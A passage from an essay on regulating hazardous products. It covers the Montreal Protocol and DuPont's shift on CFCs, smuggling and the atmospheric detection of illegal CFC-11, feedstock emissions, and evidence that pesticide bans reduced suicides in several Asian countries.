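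In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits. It wanted a cap on production, not a ban, but a cap was enough to change the market, because manufacturers would hesitate to design new products around a chemical that might run short. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere as well. Within a week, DuPont's management decided to phase out CFCs completely.

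### Why a tenfold price rise was affordable

By 1986 DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. This sounds prohibitive, but the refrigerant was a very small part of the price of an appliance. The figures below are illustrative, with a substitute that costs eight times as much as the CFC:

| | CFC | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Price of refrigerant per kilogram | $2.00 | $16.00 |
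| Cost of making it per kilogram | $1.90 | $12.00 |
| Refrigerant bill for one refrigerator (0.25 kg) | $0.50 | $4.00 |
| Chemical company's margin on one refrigerator | $0.025 | $1.00 |

If the refrigerator sells for $500, the more expensive refrigerant adds $3.50, or 0.7%. If a redesigned compressor adds another $15, the total increase is still under 4%.

If a manufacturer of a million refrigerators a year switched alone, it would pay an extra $3.5 million a year for refrigerant, and its customers would notice no improvement. If every manufacturer has to switch, they all face the same cost and can pass it on. The chemical company earns forty times as much per refrigerator from the substitute, or twenty times as much in total if demand halves. This has to cover research and new factories, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars for the real substitutes.

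Owners of existing equipment were harder to satisfy. About 140 million American cars had air conditioners that needed occasional CFC refills, and DuPont planned to stop making the chemicals in 1994. Carmakers lobbied for more time. The US government, worried about angry voters, asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year.

### How the Montreal Protocol held countries together

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer in September 1987. It initially covered five CFCs and three halons, which are related chemicals used to put out fires. Industrial countries had to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1998. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a member could not meet its target by closing factories and importing the same gases.

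A country that stayed outside the treaty could in principle benefit from the ozone layer while others paid to protect it. It could also attract the CFC factories that members were closing. To address both problems, the Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals between members and non-members, and threatened bans on trade in products made with them. As more countries joined, an outsider stood to lose more suppliers and customers.

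A threat alone was not enough to bring poorer countries into the treaty. Industrial countries used over 80% of all CFCs, and developing countries argued that they themselves had not caused the problem. But developing countries' use was growing quickly, and the treaty could have failed without them. They received later deadlines, and from 1990 industrial countries paid into a Multilateral Fund that helped with the cost of switching. Many developing countries also wanted a right to the new technology. The industrial countries promised to help them get access to it but rejected compulsory licensing, so DuPont and its rivals kept control of their patents.

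The members also met regularly to revise the limits. Expert panels, which included engineers from industry, advised them on what was technically possible. In 1989 the technology panel thought that countries could cut CFC use by over 95% by 2000, and in 1991 it thought they could end nearly all use between 1995 and 1997. The deadlines for industrial countries moved accordingly:

| Meeting | Main changes for industrial countries |
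|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve use of five CFCs by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | End use of those CFCs by 2000; add other chemicals |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End use of most CFCs by 1996 and of halons by 1994; set binding limits on HCFCs |
| Vienna, 1995 | End use of HCFCs by 2020, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment |

Exemptions for "essential uses" made the stricter deadlines easier to accept. They also gave industries something to lobby for, as the American carmakers did.

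World production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers it, said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, although smugglers and secret producers kept some CFCs on the market. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly, because the gases last for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that concentrations over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole. The WMO expects the ozone layer to recover there by around 2066 and over most of the rest of the world by 2040.

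### Which came first, the substitutes or the treaty

One view is that governments could agree on a treaty because substitutes already existed. Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement refrigerant in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion from theory. In his model, each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefits with everyone, so a large group of countries will keep to a treaty only if the cuts are cheap, in which case they would have made most of them without it.

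Dugoua tested the claim that the substitutes were ready. She counted US patents that mentioned any of 14 candidate substitutes and compared them with patents on 28 industrial pollutants unrelated to ozone, for which patenting had followed a similar trend before 1987. The average substitute had appeared in about five patents a year. Between 1988 and 1992 it appeared in about 21 more each year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400%. A second method, which used a weighted mix of pollutants to match the substitutes' earlier record, gave an increase of about 135%.

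Patent filings for substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed, which suggests that companies had not done the work earlier and kept it secret. If they had, Dugoua argues, they would have rushed to file as soon as the treaty was signed, for fear that a competitor would file first. She also found that 87% of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before.

Dugoua's comparison can't separate the effect of the 1987 treaty from that of the later amendments and national laws, as she acknowledges. New evidence in 1988 that CFCs caused the ozone hole may also have encouraged research. She checked whether consumer pressure explained the increase in patents and found that they also rose for substitutes with purely industrial uses. But the new evidence could also have encouraged research by convincing companies that stricter rules were coming.

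The two sides partly mean different things by "substitute". In 1987 chemists knew which molecules looked promising for refrigeration, but they still had to test them for toxicity, work out how to make them cheaply in bulk and adapt equipment to them. The treaty seems to have sped up this work considerably. DuPont had revived its research in 1986, and spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993. A year later, DuPont announced that it would begin production by the end of 1990.

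The best evidence that the treaty produced substitutes comes from the electronics industry. The industry considered the solvent CFC-113 essential for cleaning circuit boards, and chemical companies thought it would be harder to replace than the main refrigerants. The US military's specifications also required CFC solvents. Within a few years of the treaty, electronics firms had found other ways to clean the boards or changed their processes so the boards didn't need cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992.

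Pielke has softened his position. In an earlier version of his essay, published by Dialogue Earth as *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, he used CFCs to argue for putting "technology first". In the later version he says that technology enabled political action "and vice versa", which fits the record better. The prospect of substitutes made a 50% cut acceptable in 1987, and the binding cut gave companies a reason to finish developing the substitutes. By 1990 a complete phase-out was feasible, though negotiators had failed to get one three years earlier.

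### How far profit explains DuPont's conduct

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont turned against CFCs because it expected to profit more from substitutes. CFCs earned thin margins, while the substitutes were difficult to make, so a few companies with large research departments could expect high prices and little competition. Only a worldwide restriction on CFCs could create that market. This explanation is more convincing than the popular one, that DuPont's patents were running out, since the original patents had expired some forty years earlier and DuPont officials denied that patents played any part.

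DuPont said that it had followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week the company decided to phase out CFCs. McFarland, who recommended the decision, was the only industry member of the panel whose findings prompted it. Falkner also doubts that profit is a sufficient explanation. The producers had fought regulation for over ten years, and he considers the treaty a second-best outcome for them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to give them up but also had little to gain for a company of its size.

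The timing suggests that profit mattered but was not enough to change DuPont's position. In 1980, CFC margins were already poor and DuPont knew of possible substitutes, yet it organised opposition to new rules. By 1986 the company expected regulation, and an international treaty with a gradual timetable was much better for it than strict rules in the United States alone. The science therefore influenced DuPont at least partly by making regulation more likely.

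The market for CFC substitutes was less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms did not wait for its replacement solvent, and European aerosol makers chose hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs. In 1990 Congress imposed a windfall tax on CFCs and set limits on HCFCs. DuPont had not foreseen these setbacks, so they are weak evidence of its motives in 1986.

Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between environmental groups and companies such as DuPont a coalition of "the green and the greedy". It was possible because producers with strong research departments stood to gain from a ban, at the expense of small producers. The alliance was temporary. By 1990 environmental groups wanted to ban many HCFCs, while DuPont told Congress that HCFCs were indispensable and hoped to use them to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs.

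In 1992 Greenpeace then persuaded another company, the nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer DKK Scharfenstein, to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. Larger German manufacturers campaigned against the design before adopting it themselves, and by 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market. They did not catch on in the United States, largely because of safety rules on flammable refrigerants. American manufacturers had also already committed to HFC-134a.

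### The substitutes' own harm

HFCs don't damage the ozone layer, but some warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. In the late 1980s governments and companies were in a hurry to replace CFCs and largely ignored warnings that the substitutes might need regulating too. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). It grew mainly because HFCs were replacing CFCs and HCFCs, and because demand for cooling was rising.

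In October 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to add HFCs to the treaty. Industrial countries must cut production and consumption by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80%, and a group of very hot countries has until 2047 to reach 85%. The amendment does not ban HFCs completely, and some uses, such as certain fire-suppression systems in aircraft, still lack a fully workable alternative. The Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with a future in which HFC emissions almost tripled by 2050.

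World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members have met their first targets. In developing countries the decline began in 2023, a year before most of them had to freeze their use. Some of that early decline may be misleading. These countries' limits depend partly on how much they used in 2020–2022, so importers had a reason to buy heavily in those years and could then run down their stocks. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

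Funding is less secure. At a meeting in Kigali that month, members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported. Members also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making HCFC-22. The amounts countries report still don't match what scientists measure in the atmosphere, and members asked for more research on the gap. They could not agree on new measures against illegal trade.

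## Illegal trade, detection and how much evasion a ban can bear

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries until 2010 to stop making CFCs, fourteen years longer than industrial countries. Chinese factories could therefore still legally make CFCs when American garages could no longer import them, and smugglers soon began supplying the garages from those factories.

The harm from leakage depends partly on how quickly somebody detects it. Detection means noticing the leakage and then tracing its source. Customs officers often do both at once, because a seized container has a sender and a buyer. Scientists who sample the air can notice leakage from the other side of the world without knowing who is responsible.

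### The black market of the 1990s

The United States banned the production and import of CFCs from January 1996, with a few exceptions. About 80 million American vehicles built before 1994 were still on the road, and their air conditioners ran on CFCs, sold under the trade name Freon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice*, smugglers paid as little as $2 a pound abroad and sold the gas for up to ten times as much. Converting an older car to a safer refrigerant cost up to $300. Assuming a refill took two pounds, it would cost $40 at the top black-market price of $20 a pound, saving the owner as much as $260 over converting.

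Most of the early supply of smuggled CFCs came from Russia, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history of the trade by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group whose undercover investigators met the traders. The treaty did not restrict trade in recycled CFCs, so brokers in Europe bought new gas and declared it as recycled. They then shipped it to the United States with papers that gave its final destination as Latin America or the Caribbean. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes this way and falsely recorded that it had re-exported the gas. Its manager went to prison for five years.

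Much of the trade went through Miami, where a Florida prosecutor ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among smuggled goods. In 1995 the federal government formed a task force from the FBI, the customs service, the EPA and the Justice Department. Smugglers adapted, and by January 1997 the head of the customs service reported a "dramatic shift" from Miami to the Mexican border.

Officials estimated that smugglers brought in at least 20 million pounds (about 9,000 tonnes) in 1996. Since 1994 the authorities had seized 1.5 million pounds, less than a tenth of the estimate for 1996. The task force did better at punishing smugglers than at intercepting gas. Between 1998 and mid-2003 prosecutors obtained 119 guilty pleas and convictions, and judges imposed a total of 76 years in prison and $40 million in fines.

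European authorities were slower to act. In one of their first big cases, a German company, Taifun, imported CFCs from China, where they cost $2 a kilogram, and sold them for up to $35, claiming that they were recycled gas from German military stockpiles. The case began when a Belgian buyer noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders and had the gas tested. It contained no impurities, so it could not have been recycled. A Chinese exporter later told undercover investigators that some clients asked him to reduce the purity of new gas so that it would pass as recycled.

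The Environmental Investigation Agency credits the decline of the American and European black markets to prosecutions in the United States and to new European rules against selling and using CFCs. Demand was also bound to shrink as owners scrapped or converted cars built before 1994. The two effects are hard to separate, but falling demand would have ended the trade eventually, even without enforcement.

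By then smuggling had spread to developing countries. India taxed CFC imports at 54% and Nepal taxed them at 5%, so traders sent the gas to Nepal and took it back into India, often on handcarts. The smuggling was visible in trade statistics, because Nepal declared 420 tonnes of imports between early 1999 and mid-2000 but used only about 50 tonnes a year. Comparisons like this became easier after 1997, when the treaty's members agreed that every country must license its imports and exports. In the 2000s the Multilateral Fund also paid China to close its CFC plants by 2007, three years before the treaty's deadline.

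### Inferring emissions from the air

Licences and customs checks could not detect a factory that sold its gas within one country and did not report making it. That happened with CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly to make insulating foam. Reported production had ended worldwide by 2010.

Scientists can estimate how much of the gas the whole world emits without visiting any factories. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a small, fairly steady fraction of the CFC-11 in the air each year. With no emissions, the total would fall by the amount destroyed. If it falls by less, new emissions must have made up the difference:

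emissions = amount destroyed + change in the total

The change is negative when the total is falling. The figures below are rounded but close to the real ones. They are based on an average lifetime of 54 years for a CFC-11 molecule, so sunlight destroys one fifty-fourth of the total each year.

| Thousand tonnes of CFC-11 | A year before 2013 | A year in 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| In the atmosphere | 5,400 | 5,400 |
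| Destroyed during the year | 100 | 100 |
| Change in the total | −45 | −30 |
| Emissions implied | 55 | 70 |

The exact lifetime is uncertain. If it is 60 years, sunlight destroys only 90,000 tonnes a year and both estimates of emissions fall by 10,000 tonnes, but the increase between them is still 15,000 tonnes. The method is therefore much better at detecting a change in emissions than at measuring their level.

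*Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence for the treaty's members. Two networks of remote stations had measured CFC-11 since the late 1970s. Its concentration fell by 0.8% a year from 2002 to 2012 but by only 0.5% a year from 2014 to 2018. Average emissions rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to about 69,000 in 2014–2017. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) first reported the increase in 2018, five years after it began.

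The slower decline had several possible causes. Natural sources were easy to rule out, because air trapped in old polar snow contains essentially no CFC-11. Old foam and equipment still hold a large stock of the gas, known as the "bank", which might have begun leaking faster, but analyses of the bank made this unlikely. Changes in the winds that mix the atmosphere could also have distorted the estimates, and the scientists who discovered the slowdown thought this might explain as much as half of the increase in emissions. A later analysis corrected for winds and still found an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 7,000. The remaining explanation was that somebody was making CFC-11 again.

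### Tracing CFC-11 to eastern China

The first clue to the location was that concentrations in the northern hemisphere exceeded those in the southern by more than before. Air mixes slowly across the equator, so the new source was probably in the north.

To locate the emissions more precisely, scientists needed stations close enough to catch polluted air before it dispersed. They had two, one at Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and one on the Japanese island of Hateruma. When the wind carried pollution to Gosan, CFC-11 rose briefly above its background level of about 230 parts per trillion. These peaks grew after 2012, and some reached 50 to 70 parts per trillion above the background. The scientists then used computer models of the wind to find the pattern of emissions that best reproduced the peaks at the two stations.

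They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. According to Chipperfield and colleagues, this explains 60% of the global increase, plus or minus 40 percentage points. Nobody has located the rest. NASA, which helps fund one of the networks, says this is because few parts of the world have a monitoring station downwind.

Even where monitoring stations exist, air samples can trace emissions to a region but not to a factory, and they detect only the gas that escapes. With insulating foam, 25–45% of the CFC-11 escapes during production and installation, and the rest leaks out of the foam over many years. Secret production was therefore probably two to four times as large as the extra emissions.

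Investigators on the ground had to find the users. The Environmental Investigation Agency interviewed 21 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces, and 18 of them confirmed using CFC-11. Environmental officials in Shandong province had already warned in 2016, two years before the NOAA scientists published their findings, that the foam industry was still using large amounts of illegally made CFC-11.

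After the discovery became public, the Chinese government began a nationwide enforcement effort. Global CFC-11 emissions fell to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below the average for 2008–2012, and the drop in eastern China accounted for more than half of the global fall. Enforcement may not explain the whole decline, because some of the secret plants may have closed before the discovery became public. CFC-11 factories often also produce CFC-12 and use carbon tetrachloride as a raw material, and eastern China's emissions of these two chemicals had begun to fall in about 2016 and 2017.

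A return to the old level is also weaker evidence than it seems, because emissions should have kept falling after 2010 as the bank of old foam and equipment emptied. Chipperfield and colleagues estimated the unexplained excess that remained in 2019 at 1,000 to 50,000 tonnes.

This kind of detection depends on monitoring stations that need continued funding. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The size of the ozone hole is a poor substitute for this monitoring because it varies with the weather. The 2025 hole was unusually small. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, but long-term recovery was still on track, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

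### Emissions that the treaty allows

The largest known threat to the ozone layer's recovery now comes from lawful production. The Montreal Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (raw materials for other chemicals). In the 1990s the treaty's technical advisers estimated that well-run plants lost only about 0.5% of what they produced, and expected feedstock emissions to decline.

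Both expectations were wrong. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, report that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They put typical losses at 3.6%, of which 2.5% occurs during production, 0.5% during distribution and 0.6% when the feedstock is turned into the final product. Air samples again revealed the problem. They showed that carbon tetrachloride emissions stayed at tens of thousands of tonnes a year after 2010, far more than a loss rate of 0.5% could explain.

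Some of the growth comes from the treaty's success. The Kigali Amendment restricts HFCs, and chemical companies use carbon tetrachloride to make the newest refrigerants that are replacing them. Other feedstocks go into plastics, including one used in electric car batteries.

Reimann and colleagues projected when the chlorine and bromine that destroy ozone would return to their 1980 level over the middle latitudes:

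| Feedstock losses from 2024 | Return to 1980 level |
|---|---|
| None | 2065 |
| 0.5% of production, as first assumed | 2066 |
| Current rates, mostly 3.6% | 2073 (range 2072–2077) |

If the advisers had been right about the loss rate, the exemption would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery by about one year. At current loss rates, the delay is about seven years longer. The projection depends on guesses about demand for refrigerants and plastics, and the delay would be well over ten years if all feedstock production kept growing at its recent rate until 2050. Susan Solomon, a co-author, called feedstocks "a bug in the system" in an MIT account.

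Feedstocks are only one reason for the later dates. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* reports that the expected return date had already slipped from 2049 in the 2006 assessment to 2066 in the 2022 assessment, partly because scientists revised their models and found that old equipment was leaking more than expected. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

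The secret CFC-11 production did little damage by comparison. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that it will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and up to about three years over Antarctica. They measured recovery differently from the feedstock study, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the feedstock exemption seems to do several times as much damage as the illegal production. Better policing would not prevent that damage, because the companies using the exemption are breaking no rule.

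### Cumulative harm and single-act harm

The ozone layer could bear this much evasion because the harm from CFCs is cumulative. In the models that Chipperfield and colleagues reviewed, every million tonnes of CFC-11 delays global recovery by about three years. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year therefore delays recovery by about two weeks for each year it continues. CFC-11 emissions peaked in 1987 at about 350,000 tonnes a year. A ban that removes 99% of such emissions prevents about 99% of their harm, and it matters little who emits the rest.

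Harm works differently when a single act can cause a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people have some dangerous technology and that each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of using it to cause a disaster. The expected number of disasters is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 a year. If a ban cuts the number of holders by 99%, to 10,000, the expected number of disasters also falls by 99%, to 0.1 a year. But the chance of at least one disaster in a year is still 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 10%.

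| Holders left | Expected disasters a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 10% |

The 99% reduction is still the right measure of success if each disaster is bad but limited. But if a single disaster would be catastrophic, people will care more about the chance that any happens, and a 63% chance over ten years may be unacceptable.

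The calculation also assumes that the ban removes dangerous and harmless holders at the same rate. The people most willing to break the law may be the least likely to give the technology up. Suppose instead that 100 of the million holders are determined to cause harm and each has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding in a given year, while everyone else has a 1 in 200,000 chance. The expected total is again 10 disasters a year, about five from each group. If the ban removes 99% of the ordinary holders but only half of the determined ones, the total number of holders still falls by 99%. The expected number of disasters, however, falls only to about 2.5 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

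CFC smuggling did not pose this problem. The people who evaded the ban wanted cold air in their cars or cheap foam, and a kilogram of their gas did no more damage than anyone else's. Governments could also discover the illegal emissions five years late and still prevent most of the harm. When a single act can cause the harm, somebody has to find the dangerous holder before the act, and distant monitoring stations can't detect a person running an AI model on a private computer as they can detect CFCs.

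One objection, which the figures support, is that making disasters rarer and later is very valuable even if a ban can't prevent them all. With a million equally dangerous holders, the first disaster would come after about five weeks on average, compared with about ten years for 10,000 holders. In that time, people could develop defences, and the technology might become obsolete. Even the leaky ban that misses half of the determined holders prevents about three-quarters of the expected disasters. But if nothing else changes, a 10% yearly risk gives a more than 99% chance of at least one disaster within fifty years, so the value of the delay depends heavily on how people use it.

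## Controls at the point of import and sale: pesticides

Suicide by pesticide poisoning is a single-act harm, since each death results from one act that nobody can detect from a distance. Noghrehchi and colleagues' *Restrictions on Pesticides and Deliberate Self-Poisoning in Sri Lanka* (2024) estimates 110,000 to 168,000 such deaths worldwide each year, about one in five suicides. They are especially common in poorer farming regions, where families keep pesticides at home. Several Asian governments have reduced these deaths by banning the few products that caused most of them.

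In some ways pesticides are harder to restrict than lead additives or CFCs. Most older products, such as the weedkiller paraquat, which has been on sale since the 1960s, are long out of patent, and many companies in several countries make them. Millions of smallholders need pesticides to protect their crops, and no government can inspect all their sheds.

### How control at import and sale works

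Controls at import and sale apply where a product enters a country or passes to its user, whoever made it. They can work even when there are too many makers to control at the source, as long as there are only a limited number of routes into the country. A government can apply them alone while foreign factories keep producing, but they don't protect people in other countries. When Sri Lanka bans a pesticide, only Sri Lanka loses its supply, whereas Britain could have cut off most of the world's tetraethyl lead.

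Most countries combine several controls:

1. **Registration.** A company gives the regulator data on a pesticide's toxicity, its environmental effects and how well it works. The regulator approves the product for particular uses or refuses it. Registrations usually expire, so a regulator can remove a product by declining to renew it.
2. **Import licences.** Customs officers release a shipment only if the importer has permission to bring in that product. A government can phase a pesticide out by allowing less of it each year.
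3. **Licensed shops.** Sri Lanka's Control of Pesticides Act of 1980 allows only authorised shops to sell pesticides. Shopkeepers must attend a one-day course and pass a written exam, according to *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning*. The course covers storage, labels and toxicity, but not how to recognise a customer at risk of suicide.
4. **Conditions on buyers.** Some countries require a signature or a prescription, or let only professionals apply the product.

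Conditions on shops and buyers have done less than bans to prevent deaths. The review *Paraquat at 63* (2025) reports that countries often began by changing the product or limiting its use, then banned it when deaths did not fall. South Korea adopted a plan to manage paraquat in 1999 and revised it in 2005, but deaths remained high. A likely reason is that nearly every customer is a farmer with an ordinary use for the product, so checks at the counter turn few people away. The pesticide is then kept at home, where anyone in the household can reach it. *Pharmacist gatekeeper interventions for suicide prevention* reports that safer storage at home has not helped either.

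### Measuring the effect of a ban

Three studies provide the strongest evidence that pesticide bans reduce suicides. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017) examined Sri Lanka's ban on three pesticides between 2008 and 2011. *Bans of WHO Class I Pesticides in Bangladesh* (Chowdhury, Dewan and colleagues, 2017) examined the country's removal of the most toxic pesticides from farming in 2000. *Impact of paraquat regulation on suicide in South Korea* (Cha, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined the paraquat ban of 2011–2012.

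In all three studies, the researchers fit a trend to the deaths before the ban, extend it into the years after the ban and compare it with the deaths that occurred. In Sri Lanka, pesticide suicides in 2015 were 0.49 times the number projected from the earlier trend. That implies about 900 deaths instead of about 1,840. The researchers' own estimate is 937 fewer deaths.

| Deaths per 100,000 people | Suicides by pesticide | Deaths by other means | Total | Pesticide suicides in the final year, against the earlier trend |
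|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka, 2011 to 2015 | 8.5 to 4.2 | 9.9 to 10.1 | 18.3 to 14.3 | 51% lower |
| Bangladesh, 1996 to 2014 | 6.3 to 2.2 | 7.7 to 8.3 | 14.0 to 10.5 | 57% lower |
| South Korea, 2011 to 2013 | 5.3 to 2.7 | 29.6 to 27.6 | 34.9 to 30.3 | 37% lower |

The rates cannot be compared between countries because the studies cover different age groups. The Bangladeshi figures for other means and for the total also include accidents, which the police count together with suicides as "unnatural deaths".

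### Sri Lanka's successive bans

Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose from about 17 per 100,000 in 1977 to 47 in 1995, one of the highest in the world. The government banned the most toxic pesticides in stages from 1984, with major bans in 1995 and 1998. By 2005 the rate had fallen to 24. *Policymaking ‘under the radar’* (Pearson and colleagues, 2013) recounts a 2007 study by David Gunnell and colleagues, which found that the decline tracked pesticide regulation more closely than it tracked employment, divorce, overall pesticide use or the civil war. Better transport and medical care may also have contributed.

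Pesticides still caused many deaths, and hospital records showed which ones to ban next. Paraquat and two insecticides, dimethoate and fenthion, accounted for 75% of the fatal pesticide poisonings in a large group of hospital patients. In 2008 the government announced that it would phase out imports of all three over three years.

Pesticide suicides halved between 2011 and 2015, while the rate of suicide by other means rose by only 2%. That small rise understates how many people may have switched methods, because suicide by other means had been falling and by 2015 was well above that earlier trend. Knipe and colleagues put the excess at 394 deaths in a table but 645 in their text. The lower figure fits better with their separate estimate that total suicides were 495 below the trend. Using that figure, if every excess death was due to switching, then switching offset about two-fifths of the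 fall in pesticide suicides.

Unemployment was falling over the same period, and health care may have been improving, but both changes were too gradual to explain such a sharp drop in deaths. Farmers' overall pesticide use fell until 2012 and then rose somewhat, while deaths kept falling. The researchers still advise caution about any time trend from a single country.

Rice yields rose over the study period. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* (Manuweera, Eddleston and colleagues, 2008) had already examined whether the bans of the 1990s harmed farming, and later researchers cite it as evidence that they did not. Farmers had switched to less toxic insecticides.

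### Bangladesh

Bangladesh restricted or banned 21 pesticides between 1996 and 2007. The most important step came in 2000, when it ended the farm use of every pesticide in Class I, the World Health Organization's category for the most acutely toxic products.

Hospital admissions for pesticide poisoning hardly changed relative to the population after the ban, but the share of patients who died fell from 15.1% to 9.5%. Training and treatment guidelines may have helped, but Chowdhury and colleagues found no sign of a consistent, marked improvement in care.

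The national estimate is less certain. The researchers calculate that 35,071 fewer people died by pesticide suicide in 2001–2014 than the earlier trend predicted, but they projected that trend over fourteen years from only five years of pre-ban data. The same method gives 76,642 fewer unnatural deaths of all kinds, more than twice as many. A pesticide ban can't explain why deaths from other causes also fell so far below their trend, so either something else was reducing deaths or the trend was a poor predictor. Suicide is also a crime in Bangladesh, which probably leads to under-reporting.

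The fall in Bangladesh did not begin until 2002, and its timing matches the bans less closely than in Sri Lanka. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that an island can control its imports more easily than a country with long land borders. They compared Bangladesh with four nearby countries and found no apparent effect of the bans on rice production, and total pesticide use grew for much of the period.

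### South Korea

South Korea banned dozens of pesticides from the 1980s onwards, with little visible effect on suicide. Cha and colleagues think this was because the early bans missed the products that caused most of the deaths. In November 2011 the government cancelled the renewal of paraquat's registration, and in October 2012 it banned sales of the product.

Several details link the drop in deaths to the ban. Pesticide suicides were already declining, but in 2013 they were 37% below that trend. Most of the difference was in the category that includes weedkillers. The decline in pesticide suicides accounted for 91% of the fall in the total suicide rate in rural areas between 2011 and 2013, compared with 28% in the largest cities. Suicides by other means also fell, and crop yields rose slightly.

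South Korea banned eight insecticides at about the same time as paraquat, so the paraquat ban may not explain the whole fall in pesticide suicides. The farming population was also shrinking. According to *Trends in pesticide suicide in South Korea, 1983–2014*, younger people had been turning to other methods since the mid-2000s, well before the ban.

Longer studies support a lasting effect but differ in how precisely they estimate it. *Longer term impact of pesticide bans on suicide in South Korea* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the bans averted 8,353 pesticide suicides between 2012 and 2019, and finds no effect on yields. *Long-term effectiveness of banning highly hazardous pesticides on suicide mortality* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) follows deaths until 2023 and estimates that the ban averted 10,846, with a 95% range from 567 extra deaths to 29,715 averted.

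Kim and colleagues also report that South Korea averaged 1,120 suicides a month before the ban and 1,121 a month afterwards. Pesticide suicides fell from 244 a month to 81, but suicides by other methods rose enough to offset the whole fall. This is more likely to reflect two separate trends than complete switching between methods, and the total would probably have been higher without the ban. The method that grew most had begun its rise in August 2008, more than three years before the ban, and people aged 65 and over accounted for 55% of pesticide suicides but only 7% of deaths by that method.

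### How well the result holds elsewhere

In *Preventing suicide by restricting access to Highly Hazardous Pesticides (HHPs)*, Rubbo, Tu and colleagues (2025) reviewed nine studies published since 2017. All nine found that pesticide suicides fell after a ban, by 28% to 92%. Only five of the studies measured total suicides, and four of those reported a fall. In the Indian state of Kerala, pesticide suicides fell by 48% after regional bans, but total suicides rose by 3%.

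All nine studies came from Asia, and only one had a low risk of bias throughout. A small group of researchers has produced much of this literature. Michael Eddleston, who directs a University of Edinburgh centre that campaigns for pesticide regulation as suicide prevention, co-authored all three main studies and the review. Kim and colleagues are outside this group, so their broadly similar result is more valuable.

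The bans cost governments little. *The impact of pesticide regulations in Asia on suicide* (Eddleston, 2017) put the direct cost in Sri Lanka at about $50 for each of 93,000 lives saved over twenty years. This excludes any extra costs to farmers, though Eddleston saw no sign of an effect on agriculture. Undark's *A New Strategy to Reduce Suicide by Pesticide Poisoning* (2021) notes that regulators have mostly banned older chemicals. Bans on newer pesticides with fewer alternatives could cost farmers more.

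### Why a small obstacle can prevent a death

Removing one pesticide from sale can prevent deaths, because people who cannot get it will not necessarily look for another method. In the countries with the most pesticide suicides, many of the acts are impulsive and the person has little or no intention of dying. People use whatever is at hand, and the crisis may pass within a short time.

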